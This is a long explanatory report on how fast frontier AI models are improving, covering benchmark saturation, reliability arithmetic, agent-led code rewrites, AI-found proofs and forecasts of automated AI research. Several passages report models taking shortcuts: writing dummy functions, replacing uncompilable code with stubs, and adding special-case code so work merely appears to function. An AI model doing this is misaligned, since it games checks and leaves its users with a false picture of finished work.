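# How fast frontier AI is improving, and whether it has crossed a qualitative threshold

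## What the dispute is about

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. They have improved quickly over the past two years, but forecasters, economists and engineers disagree about how quickly, whether the pace has increased, and whether the newest models differ in kind from earlier ones. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, published an essay claiming that the newest models do differ in kind. He wrote that GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model OpenAI had released days earlier, "wasn't just executing my instructions" but was making intelligent decisions, with something that felt like judgement. Several people replied to this passage, including Reece, who quotes it in *AI and taste*.

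The claim is hard to check as a description of one person's experience. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review*, made it more exact by reporting that where a prompt left room for interpretation, the model tended to choose what he would have chosen. An experimenter could test this by giving the model deliberately incomplete briefs and asking experienced engineers which reading of each they would pick. The test would check whether the model agrees with the engineers more often than its predecessors did, and about as often as the engineers agree with one another. The claim would fail if the agreement vanished on unfamiliar work, or if the model did well only where somebody had already written down what counts as success. The latter is a real possibility, since Shumer also found that the model worked best when he set up clear pass/fail tests in advance, and writing such tests means doing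 a good part of the judging before the model starts.

### How the models learn

To build a frontier model, developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which gives it broad knowledge and fluent prose. A growing part of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever earned a higher score.

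DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a simple case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, DeepSeek's method compares groups of the model's own outputs against predefined rules, without a separate critic model. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong one scores none, the group averages 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The procedure then makes solutions like the right ones more likely and solutions like the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those gaps. Training of this sort produces reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

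The method needs a reliable score, so it suits verifiable tasks, where a program can check success quickly and automatically. The usual example is writing code that must pass tests. Much valuable work has no such check. A firm may not find out for years whether it built the right product, and a scientist with two conflicting results often has to decide which to trust before anyone can resolve the conflict. This report uses "judgement" to mean choosing well in such cases. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how far the skill a model gains on verifiable tasks carries over to tasks that need judgement.

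Developers also give models tools. An agent is a model that uses these tools over many steps to finish a task, for instance by running code, reading the error message and trying again. Stanford HAI describes 2025 as the year agents went from answering questions to completing tasks, although they still failed about one attempt in three on structured tests. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work across several operating systems, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model the company released in November 2026, lists 89.3% on part of a later version of the test.

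### Saturation and Humanity's Last Exam

OSWorld is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models with one another and over time. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that people can no longer use it to tell them apart. Stanford HAI finds that benchmarks meant to stay hard for years now become saturated in months.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam to stay difficult for longer. Its 2,500 questions are at the limits of expert knowledge in many subjects and have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8%. Twenty-two months later, on 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude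 Mythos 5.2* that the model scored 74.2%.

The comparison between those two scores is imperfect because Fable 5.2 had tools and o1 did not. Results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, give some idea of how much tools matter. It scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that reproduces the results. (Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on a site the block missed.) The early scores were also low partly because Phan and colleagues kept questions that the models of the day failed. A new model of equal ability that made different mistakes would have scored somewhat higher. Neither the tools nor the choice of questions comes close to explaining a rise of 66 percentage points.

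The exam had not reached saturation by November 2026. The four scores in Anthropic's table range from 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 74.2% for Fable 5.2, and a 17-point gap is enough to distinguish leading models. But there is little room left for higher scores, and perhaps less than the percentages suggest, because some questions on any benchmark are faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%. A successor, HLE-Diamond, is already in use. It is a refined set of 1,000 questions included in *AI Model Evaluations*, the catalogue of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

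Phan and colleagues warned in the paper introducing Humanity's Last Exam that a high score would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously. Every question on the exam has a known answer, while researchers work largely on questions that have not been answered yet.

Percentage scores also distort the pace of change. In a common statistical model of testing, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the test-taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If ability rises one unit at a time, from three units below the difficulty to three above, the expected score goes 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. Each step is the same gain in ability, but the score rises by 7 points at either end and by 23 in the middle. An observer who saw only part of this range would mistake the middle steps for a breakthrough or the last steps for a stall in progress. Forecasters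 therefore prefer measures without a ceiling. One is the capability index, a single ability score estimated from many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

People who say AI has crossed a threshold may mean any of four things. Some mean that AI now improves more each month than it used to. Some mean a sudden jump, in which one model performs well above the trend set by earlier models. Others mean that models have become reliable enough that it is worth giving them work without supervising it. And some mean a change in kind, such as the arrival of judgement in systems that previously only carried out instructions. Shumer (2026) combines all four in *Something big is happening in AI*, describing a much faster pace since 2025, something that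 "clicked" in 2026, four-hour absences from the computer while the model worked, and "a different thing entirely".

A large gain on a benchmark can leave open whether a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised, whether progress is speeding up, and whether the model's judgement has improved. The Remote Labor Index tests models on paid freelance projects. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of them and its successor, Fable 5.2, completed 41.3%. That is a large gain between consecutive versions, but Fable 5.2 still failed almost 59% of the projects, and no client would leave work unsupervised at that failure rate. Showing that progress has sped up would take a long series of dated scores, rather than one comparison between two versions. The gain also doesn't establish better judgement, since a model might complete more projects by making better choices or just by producing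 fewer faulty files.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reached a similarly mixed conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. The evidence was fairly thin, since METR relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic also had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it.

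A model can also cross the practical threshold without any jump in ability. Suppose that checking its work takes half an hour and catches every fault in time, while a fault that slips through takes ten hours to repair. Skipping the check saves time on average only if fewer than one job in twenty goes wrong. A model that improves from 94% to 96% reliability meets that condition, so its user can stop checking, although the gain would barely register on a benchmark. If an uncaught fault takes a hundred hours to repair, fewer than one job in two hundred can go wrong, and the same model is far from reliable enough. The level at which AI can safely be left unchecked therefore depends on the job.

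Whether delegating work to AI is worthwhile also depends on price. FrontierCode 2.0 sets agents 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects and grades them on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at one of its middle effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per word of input and output, averaged $12.82 at its highest setting for nearly the same score. A manager who compared price lists would pick the wrong model for that work. If finished jobs become cheaper, delegating them can become worthwhile even if the best attainable score doesn't change.

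Ability is also uneven across tasks, which helps explain why sensible people report such different impressions of the same model. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that the difference shows on hard, complex or long tasks. Someone who mostly drafts emails may therefore have noticed no jump. Mowshowitz also quotes the phrase "jagged AGI" from Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. It means roughly human-level general ability with gaps in it. Stanford HAI gives an example from 2025, when a Google model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. If there has been a qualitative change, it may have happened in some fields, such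 as programming, and not in others.

### Who looks at what

Forecasters mainly look at trends. They fit curves to scores over time and ask whether the slope has changed. They are interested in any one model mostly as another data point.

Engineers look at the work they delegate. Franzen singles out two things a software team can measure for itself: how long a change takes to get through review, and how often someone has to redirect the agent. Both come closer to the practical threshold than a benchmark score does, but few teams publish them, and the accounts that circulate tend to be testimonials selected by vendors. Engineers also disagree with one another. Reece, a developer who admired the same OpenAI model as Shumer, doubted that it had the kind of taste that matters for a product. He argued that AI could build a version of an app but not the version he wanted, because he does not know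 what he wants until he has built several ideas and thrown most of them out.

Economists look at use and output: how many firms have adopted AI, how intensively they use it, and what has happened to employment and production since. These figures lag behind AI's capabilities. Pavón, though not writing as an economist, makes the economists' point in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that markets, regulation, procurement cycles and organisational inertia all stand between a capable model and its effects. He also complains that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal. *Fact checking AI claims*, another reply to the essay, grants that AI's abilities are advancing fast but uses economic data to argue that the alarm is misplaced.

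These different kinds of evidence have led to three main views. The first, Shumer's, is that AI has moved from following instructions to exercising judgement. The second is that progress is accelerating towards the point at which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The third is that the gains are narrower than they appear, or will take longer to matter. People can hold parts of more than one view. Chilson and Frazier (2026), whose reply *Something big is happening in AI* borrows Shumer's title, accept that AI can complete complex tasks that would take a person a long time, but reject most of what he infers from this.

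## The view that AI has moved from following instructions to judgement

Shumer's claim about judgement comes from comparing models he had used over about a year and a half. His 5 February 2026 review of GPT-5.3 Codex describes Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, as roughly a translator from English into code, so he had to direct every step. The next few models were more like junior engineers, but one feature could still take 10 to 20 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 could take on larger pieces of work if he wrote extremely detailed instructions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 usually succeeded, but unless he spelled out the constraints, it often took the fastest plausible route, such as working around a fault without fixing its cause or writing a dummy function in place of working code. The "last 5 to 10 percent of judgment" was still missing on long, messy tasks, and GPT-5.3 Codex was the first model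 he trusted to supply it.

Shumer uses "judgement" to mean the quality of the assumptions a model makes when a prompt leaves something out. He argues that a model could acquire it because the internet holds vast amounts of human judgement, AI companies pay for more data of the same kind, and a model can learn to do anything for which data exists. The last claim is doubtful because text records people's decisions far more often than their outcomes, so a model may learn which choice is usual rather than which is right. The usual choice is often the right one in ordinary programming, which would fit what Shumer saw.

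In an essay that *Fortune* ran on 11 February, Shumer describes telling a model what an app should do and roughly how it should look, and leaving the design to it. He says the model writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and fixes whatever isn't good enough before telling him the app is ready to test. Chilson and Frazier point out that anyone could give directions like these, which are a few sentences long. If a few sentences are enough, the model is making a great many design decisions without help.

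Shumer makes a more modest claim in the review than in the essay. He says he sets up tests in advance and writes "extremely detailed prompts". He preferred Google's Gemini 3 Pro for visual styling, which is close to what most people mean by taste, and he found that GPT-5.3 Codex made some poorly thought-out decisions when it designed prompts for other agents. Together, the two pieces support the claim that GPT-5.3 Codex made good choices about how to structure and finish a program when an experienced user had carefully specified what counted as finished.

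### Other engineers' accounts

On 4 December 2025, *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) reported on a session with two OpenAI staff, Romain Huet and Aaron Friel. The session's premise was that Codex had gone from "code generator" to "true teammate". Friel asked Codex to rewrite Bazel Diff, a tool that decides which parts of a program need rebuilding, in another language while keeping it fully compatible. He chose the job because it would take longer than the talk. According to the session, humans remain fully accountable for every line of code that ships.

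Another team at OpenAI started with an empty repository, and Codex and GPT-5 generated the first files from a few templates. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and three engineers had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are batches of proposed changes. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the five months ended in January 2026 at the earliest. The project comes closer to Shumer's claim than translating existing software does, because the agents had no human-written code to copy, though OpenAI still describes the engineers as "driving" Codex.

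Christopher Chedeau, an engineer who blogs as vjeux, had more trouble at first when he used Claude to port a program from JavaScript to Rust. Claude "simplified" anything remotely complicated, invented the wrong abstractions and added special-case code to make each piece appear to work. Chedeau then gave much more prescriptive instructions, requiring a Rust equivalent for every JavaScript file and method, and had Claude write a script that placed the original source beside each new method. He had to tell Claude to preserve the complicated parts, which an experienced programmer would have known to do without asking.

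On 12 February, Reece wrote that AI was an "accelerant" that lets people iterate faster while they apply their own taste. All these engineers were handing AI much bigger jobs than a year earlier, but they differed on how much a person still had to specify.

### The witnesses' interests

Most of these witnesses work for companies that sell AI. Pavón observes that the valuation of Shumer's company rises with a sense of urgency about AI, and that a founder who evaluates the tools for a living is about the least representative user there is. In his review, Shumer also disclosed that he had recently invested in AgentRelay, which he had used to test several copies of the model working together. Wikipedia's article on the essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, includes further criticism from *Forbes*, where Paulo Carvao wrote that it "reads at times like a sales pitch", and from *The Guardian*, where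 Dan Milmo and Aisha Down recalled that Shumer had once incorrectly announced a model as the world's "top open-source model".

Pavón grants that a conflict of interest does not make Shumer wrong. Chilson and Frazier dislike nearly everything else about the essay but accept its description of what AI can do, and Reece admired the same model without working for its maker. The lack of a failure rate is a more serious weakness. One well-described success shows that a model can do something, but measuring how often it succeeds requires counting the failures too, and people seldom write essays about those. Edward Zitron, whom Wikipedia also quotes, objected that Shumer's account implies the models work without human input and get things right every time. The later feats have an advantage because outsiders can examine the results.

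### Two large rewrites

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in this had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, and he puts the AI bill at around $165,000.

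The speed also matters because eleven days leave little time for the original code to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that rewrites usually overrun because other engineers keep adding features to the original, so a nine-month estimate can turn into two years or more.

Sumner made the large decisions, which were to rewrite Bun, to use Rust, and to convert everything at once as a mechanical translation that kept the existing architecture. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map onto the other, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code and two others looked for faults. About 64 copies were running at the peak. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output, and when something went wrong he had the instructions changed instead of fixing the code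 by hand.

Some of the failures bear directly on judgement. When Sumner asked for every component to compile, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with stubs. Shumer had complained of the same shortcut in Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Sumner added a rule against long comments justifying workarounds, and the behaviour stopped within hours. But the reviewing copies did well even without an automatic check to rely on. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to an outside library and released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled cleanly and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy that had seen only the changed lines worked out what would happen and proposed the fix.

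The final check was Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged against the new version. Sumner lists it first among his reasons for being confident enough to merge so much AI-written code. Bun's account of the port lists 19 known regressions that got past the suite, all since fixed. One came from a placeholder value that Claude had marked for replacement but never replaced. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Even so, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

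GitHub took a more cautious approach to its rewrite. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in 800,000 lines of Rust, a job it could not have afforded before agents. According to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026), engineers replaced the old code in stages over about 14.5 weeks, through 128 pull requests, while continuing to ship releases. They used automated tests and human review. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI usage. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds that a team supported that engineer.

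InfoQ's figures work out to an average of more than 6,000 lines per pull request and nearly 8,000 lines a day, including weekends. One person cannot read code closely at that rate, so the tests must have done much of the checking. In both rewrites, the old program also defined correct behaviour before the work began. The rewrites are strong evidence that agents can keep working through a very long job under supervision, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what is worth building.

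### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. It states that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the primes, equals zero only on one particular line, apart from known exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

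Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had accepted every step, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. People still had to confirm that the statement proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This takes far less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are short.

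How Alpöge and Claude divided the work is less clear. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests a more equal partnership earlier on. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

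Two other AI proofs that autumn settled decades-old questions. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, outside experts Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP means that no method using a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. Leslie Valiant had posed the problem in the late 1970s.

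Yates expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Yates may well be right about finding proofs. In a lecture McBurnett describes, the mathematician Terence Tao calls for his field to give less weight to being first and more to digesting results, until each has "its right proof rather than its first proof". No program can check which proof is the right one, and the work of digesting the Riemann proof has barely begun.

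### How steady gains produce a sudden change

A model can become useful suddenly even when its underlying ability rises at a constant pace. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the task correctly is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
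|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Someone who delegates 50-step tasks would see a model go from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not, though its reliability at each step had risen by only four percentage points. A colleague who delegates ten-step tasks would see a welcome improvement but not understand why others were so excited about it.

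Better error correction has the same effect. If a model still gets 5% of steps wrong but finds and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, so its success rate on 50 steps is again 61%. This is one reason it mattered that Shumer's agent opened the app it had built and clicked through it.

The arithmetic also applies to ambiguous instructions. Suppose a brief leaves ten decisions open, and the user is satisfied only if the model settles all ten as the user would have. A model that guesses each preference correctly 80% of the time will satisfy that user on 11% of briefs, and one that does so 95% of the time will satisfy them on 60%. The user could easily feel that the model had acquired judgement, when it had become moderately better at guessing preferences, which it could already do.

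Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a version of this model for tasks measured in time. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in skilled-human time. If H is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/H).

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = H × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32H. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. Its 99% horizon would be about nine minutes, so an agent capable of long projects may still need checking on short ones.

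Under the same formula, regular doublings of the horizon rapidly raise the success rate on any particular task. For a four-hour task, the rate is 6% when the horizon is one hour, then 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% as the horizon doubles to two, four, eight and sixteen hours. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early data on AI agents reasonably well. It fitted people less well, as their success fell more slowly on long tasks, possibly because they are better at recovering from mistakes. An agent that learned to recover as people do would succeed at long tasks more often than the formula predicts.

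Researchers had an earlier version of this argument over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On several arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produced many of the jumps. If an answer earns credit only when every digit is right, smooth gains on each digit look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

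Both sides made a valid point that also applies to agents. Partial credit better shows how the model is changing, so forecasters should prefer it. But a program that is 90% correct is of little use to a client who needs one that works, so the all-or-nothing score is closer to what the client experiences. Shumer may be right that his working life changed suddenly, but that can still be poor evidence that the model differs in kind from its predecessor.

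### Whether checkable work can show judgement

*"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* (2026), a reply to Shumer from someone who teaches executives to use AI, objects that software is an unusually favourable case because it has clear criteria for success and an agent can run its own code to see whether it works. A contract review, however, depends on the client's strategic position, and a financial model depends on assumptions that no test can confirm. The reply adds that Claude Code made basic mistakes three times on the day of writing. The objection applies even more strongly to the port of Bun and the Riemann proof, which had better checks than most software.

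One answer is that checking a proof at the end does not make the choices along the way easier. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, and a long proof offers countless valid steps. Somebody or something had to choose among them without quickly learning which ones helped, and that fits the definition of judgement used here. A sceptic can respond that a computer can make up for poor choices by making a great many of them, since failed attempts do little harm when a checker catches them. The finished proof cannot settle the matter, because it contains only the steps that worked. A record of the abandoned attempts would help, since a few dead ends would suggest that Claude chose well, rather than relying on millions of attempts.

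The intricacy of a model's output doesn't settle whether it has judgement either. Ari Colaprete, whom Wikipedia quotes, argues that a language model trained to produce text with a mechanical function will tend to succeed, "even with vast intricacy". One would expect that kind of training to produce seventeen million lines of valid Lean, whether or not the model can choose well when nothing will grade the result.

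Pavón, who teaches AI law, defines judgement more strictly, as applying principles to particular circumstances in a way that is sensitive to context and accountable. Current AI systems fail the last condition because they cannot answer for their decisions. That matters for who may sign a contract or approve a treatment, but it is not evidence of whether a model's choices are good.

Shumer's observation about ambiguous prompts bears on that question more directly than the ports and proofs do, because no test suite contained his unstated preferences. But he was the only judge, and he had already seen the model's choices when he compared them with his own. A controlled test would avoid this weakness.

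## The view that progress is accelerating towards automated AI research

People who hold the second view focus on whether AI can do the research that produces better AI, more than on its general judgement. If it could, each new model would help produce the next one sooner, and progress could keep speeding up even if AI companies stopped hiring. This threshold is defined by its consequences, so a model could cross it while remaining poor at most other work.

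The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out this view in the most detail. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Two milestones

The group defines its main milestones by whether a company would rather give up its human staff or its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says an Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly where a company would rather rely on AI alone for research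 than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

No company has to make either choice, since it can keep both its staff and its AI. The definitions are still useful because they are harder to meet than a threshold for how much code AI writes. A company whose AI wrote 95% of its code but could not write the rest would soon be stuck without engineers.

The two milestones differ mostly in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This skill is close to what this report calls judgement, so the second view depends partly on the question Shumer raised.

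### From effective compute to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts dates for these milestones. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A company that triples its computing power and doubles the efficiency of its training methods raises its effective compute sixfold.

In the original version, a forecaster starts by guessing what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The trend in METR's measurements then gives the effective compute at which models would reach that horizon. A simulation projects effective compute forward, allowing for slower growth in chips, investment and staff, and for AI's help with AI research. Running it many times with different assumptions gives a spread of dates.

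In a simplified version of the calculation, the guess about doubling time matters more than the guess about the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Suppose models can now do one-hour tasks at the chosen success rate, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That takes 11 doublings, which is 44 months at four months each and about 60 months at five and a half. Requiring three working years instead would add only about six months at four months a doubling.

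Whether the doublings get faster matters more. The authors think they probably do, and call such a trend superexponential. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which amounts to an infinite horizon, and that a horizon with a fixed doubling time never becomes infinite. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the 11 doublings would take 27 months, and an unlimited number would take 40 months.

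After the Automated Coder, the arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's research taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work. Progress may then keep accelerating if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, AI far surpasses human ability within months of that point, while in others the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available.

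### The unknown horizon and the shape of the trend

The superexponential assumption is also the easiest part of the model to criticize. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 METR research note, Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing the one number behind this assumption could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to settle that number, and that estimates of uplift (how much faster people work with AI than without it) would narrow the range more.

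By August, Lifland and colleagues had accepted much of this. They wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about the shape of the trend. They kept time horizon as one way of setting the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, but added revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight.

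An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to an engineer's speed, so the authors extrapolate the excess over 1. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and D is the time the excess takes to double, the wait is

t = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

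The endpoint has a fairly small effect on the formula's result. The full model's median for U is 32 rather than 20, which would delay the Automated Coder by less than four months. The other two numbers have larger effects. An uplift of 1.2 today would move the date to May 2029, and a doubling time of ten months would move it to early 2030.

Those numbers have the weakest evidence. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The doubling time comes from comparing that survey with one from seven months earlier, which gave 1.25. The uplift above 1 had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to three and a half months because the newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. But the comparison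 is rough, because the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought the doubling was slower.

The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The authors extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it reaches an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

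Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, since the same person chose the assumptions for each. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously drawn to numbers that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own numbers.

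Kwa dropped the disputed assumption and still got an early date, which is a better sign of robustness. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes no superexponential growth in time horizons, and AI never quite automates all of AI research. If AI automates a share f of the tasks and people are the bottleneck on the rest, the same human labour produces 1/(1 − f) times as much research, which is twice as much at 50% and a hundred times as much at 99%. The model's median date for passing 99% is in 2032. But Kwa describes the inputs as basically educated guesses, some of them taken from other forecasting models, so the two models could share mistakes.

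### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, except in the last row. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | – | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
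| November 2026 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to a new version of METR's measurements, added recent models, and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement. On the simplified arithmetic above, that cut accounts for about six months of his shift.

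In August the new methods mattered more than any new result. The authors judged that events were running at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They remained very uncertain, and Lifland still gave a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. They also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down.

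The November forecast is a much bigger jump than it looks in the table, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, every forecaster thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI that could match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

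The biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

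Among the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That result deserves little weight by itself, because those simulations were very unlikely under the model and the analysis could not establish why the model had been wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending staff-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

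### Why a doubled pace implies a much larger uplift

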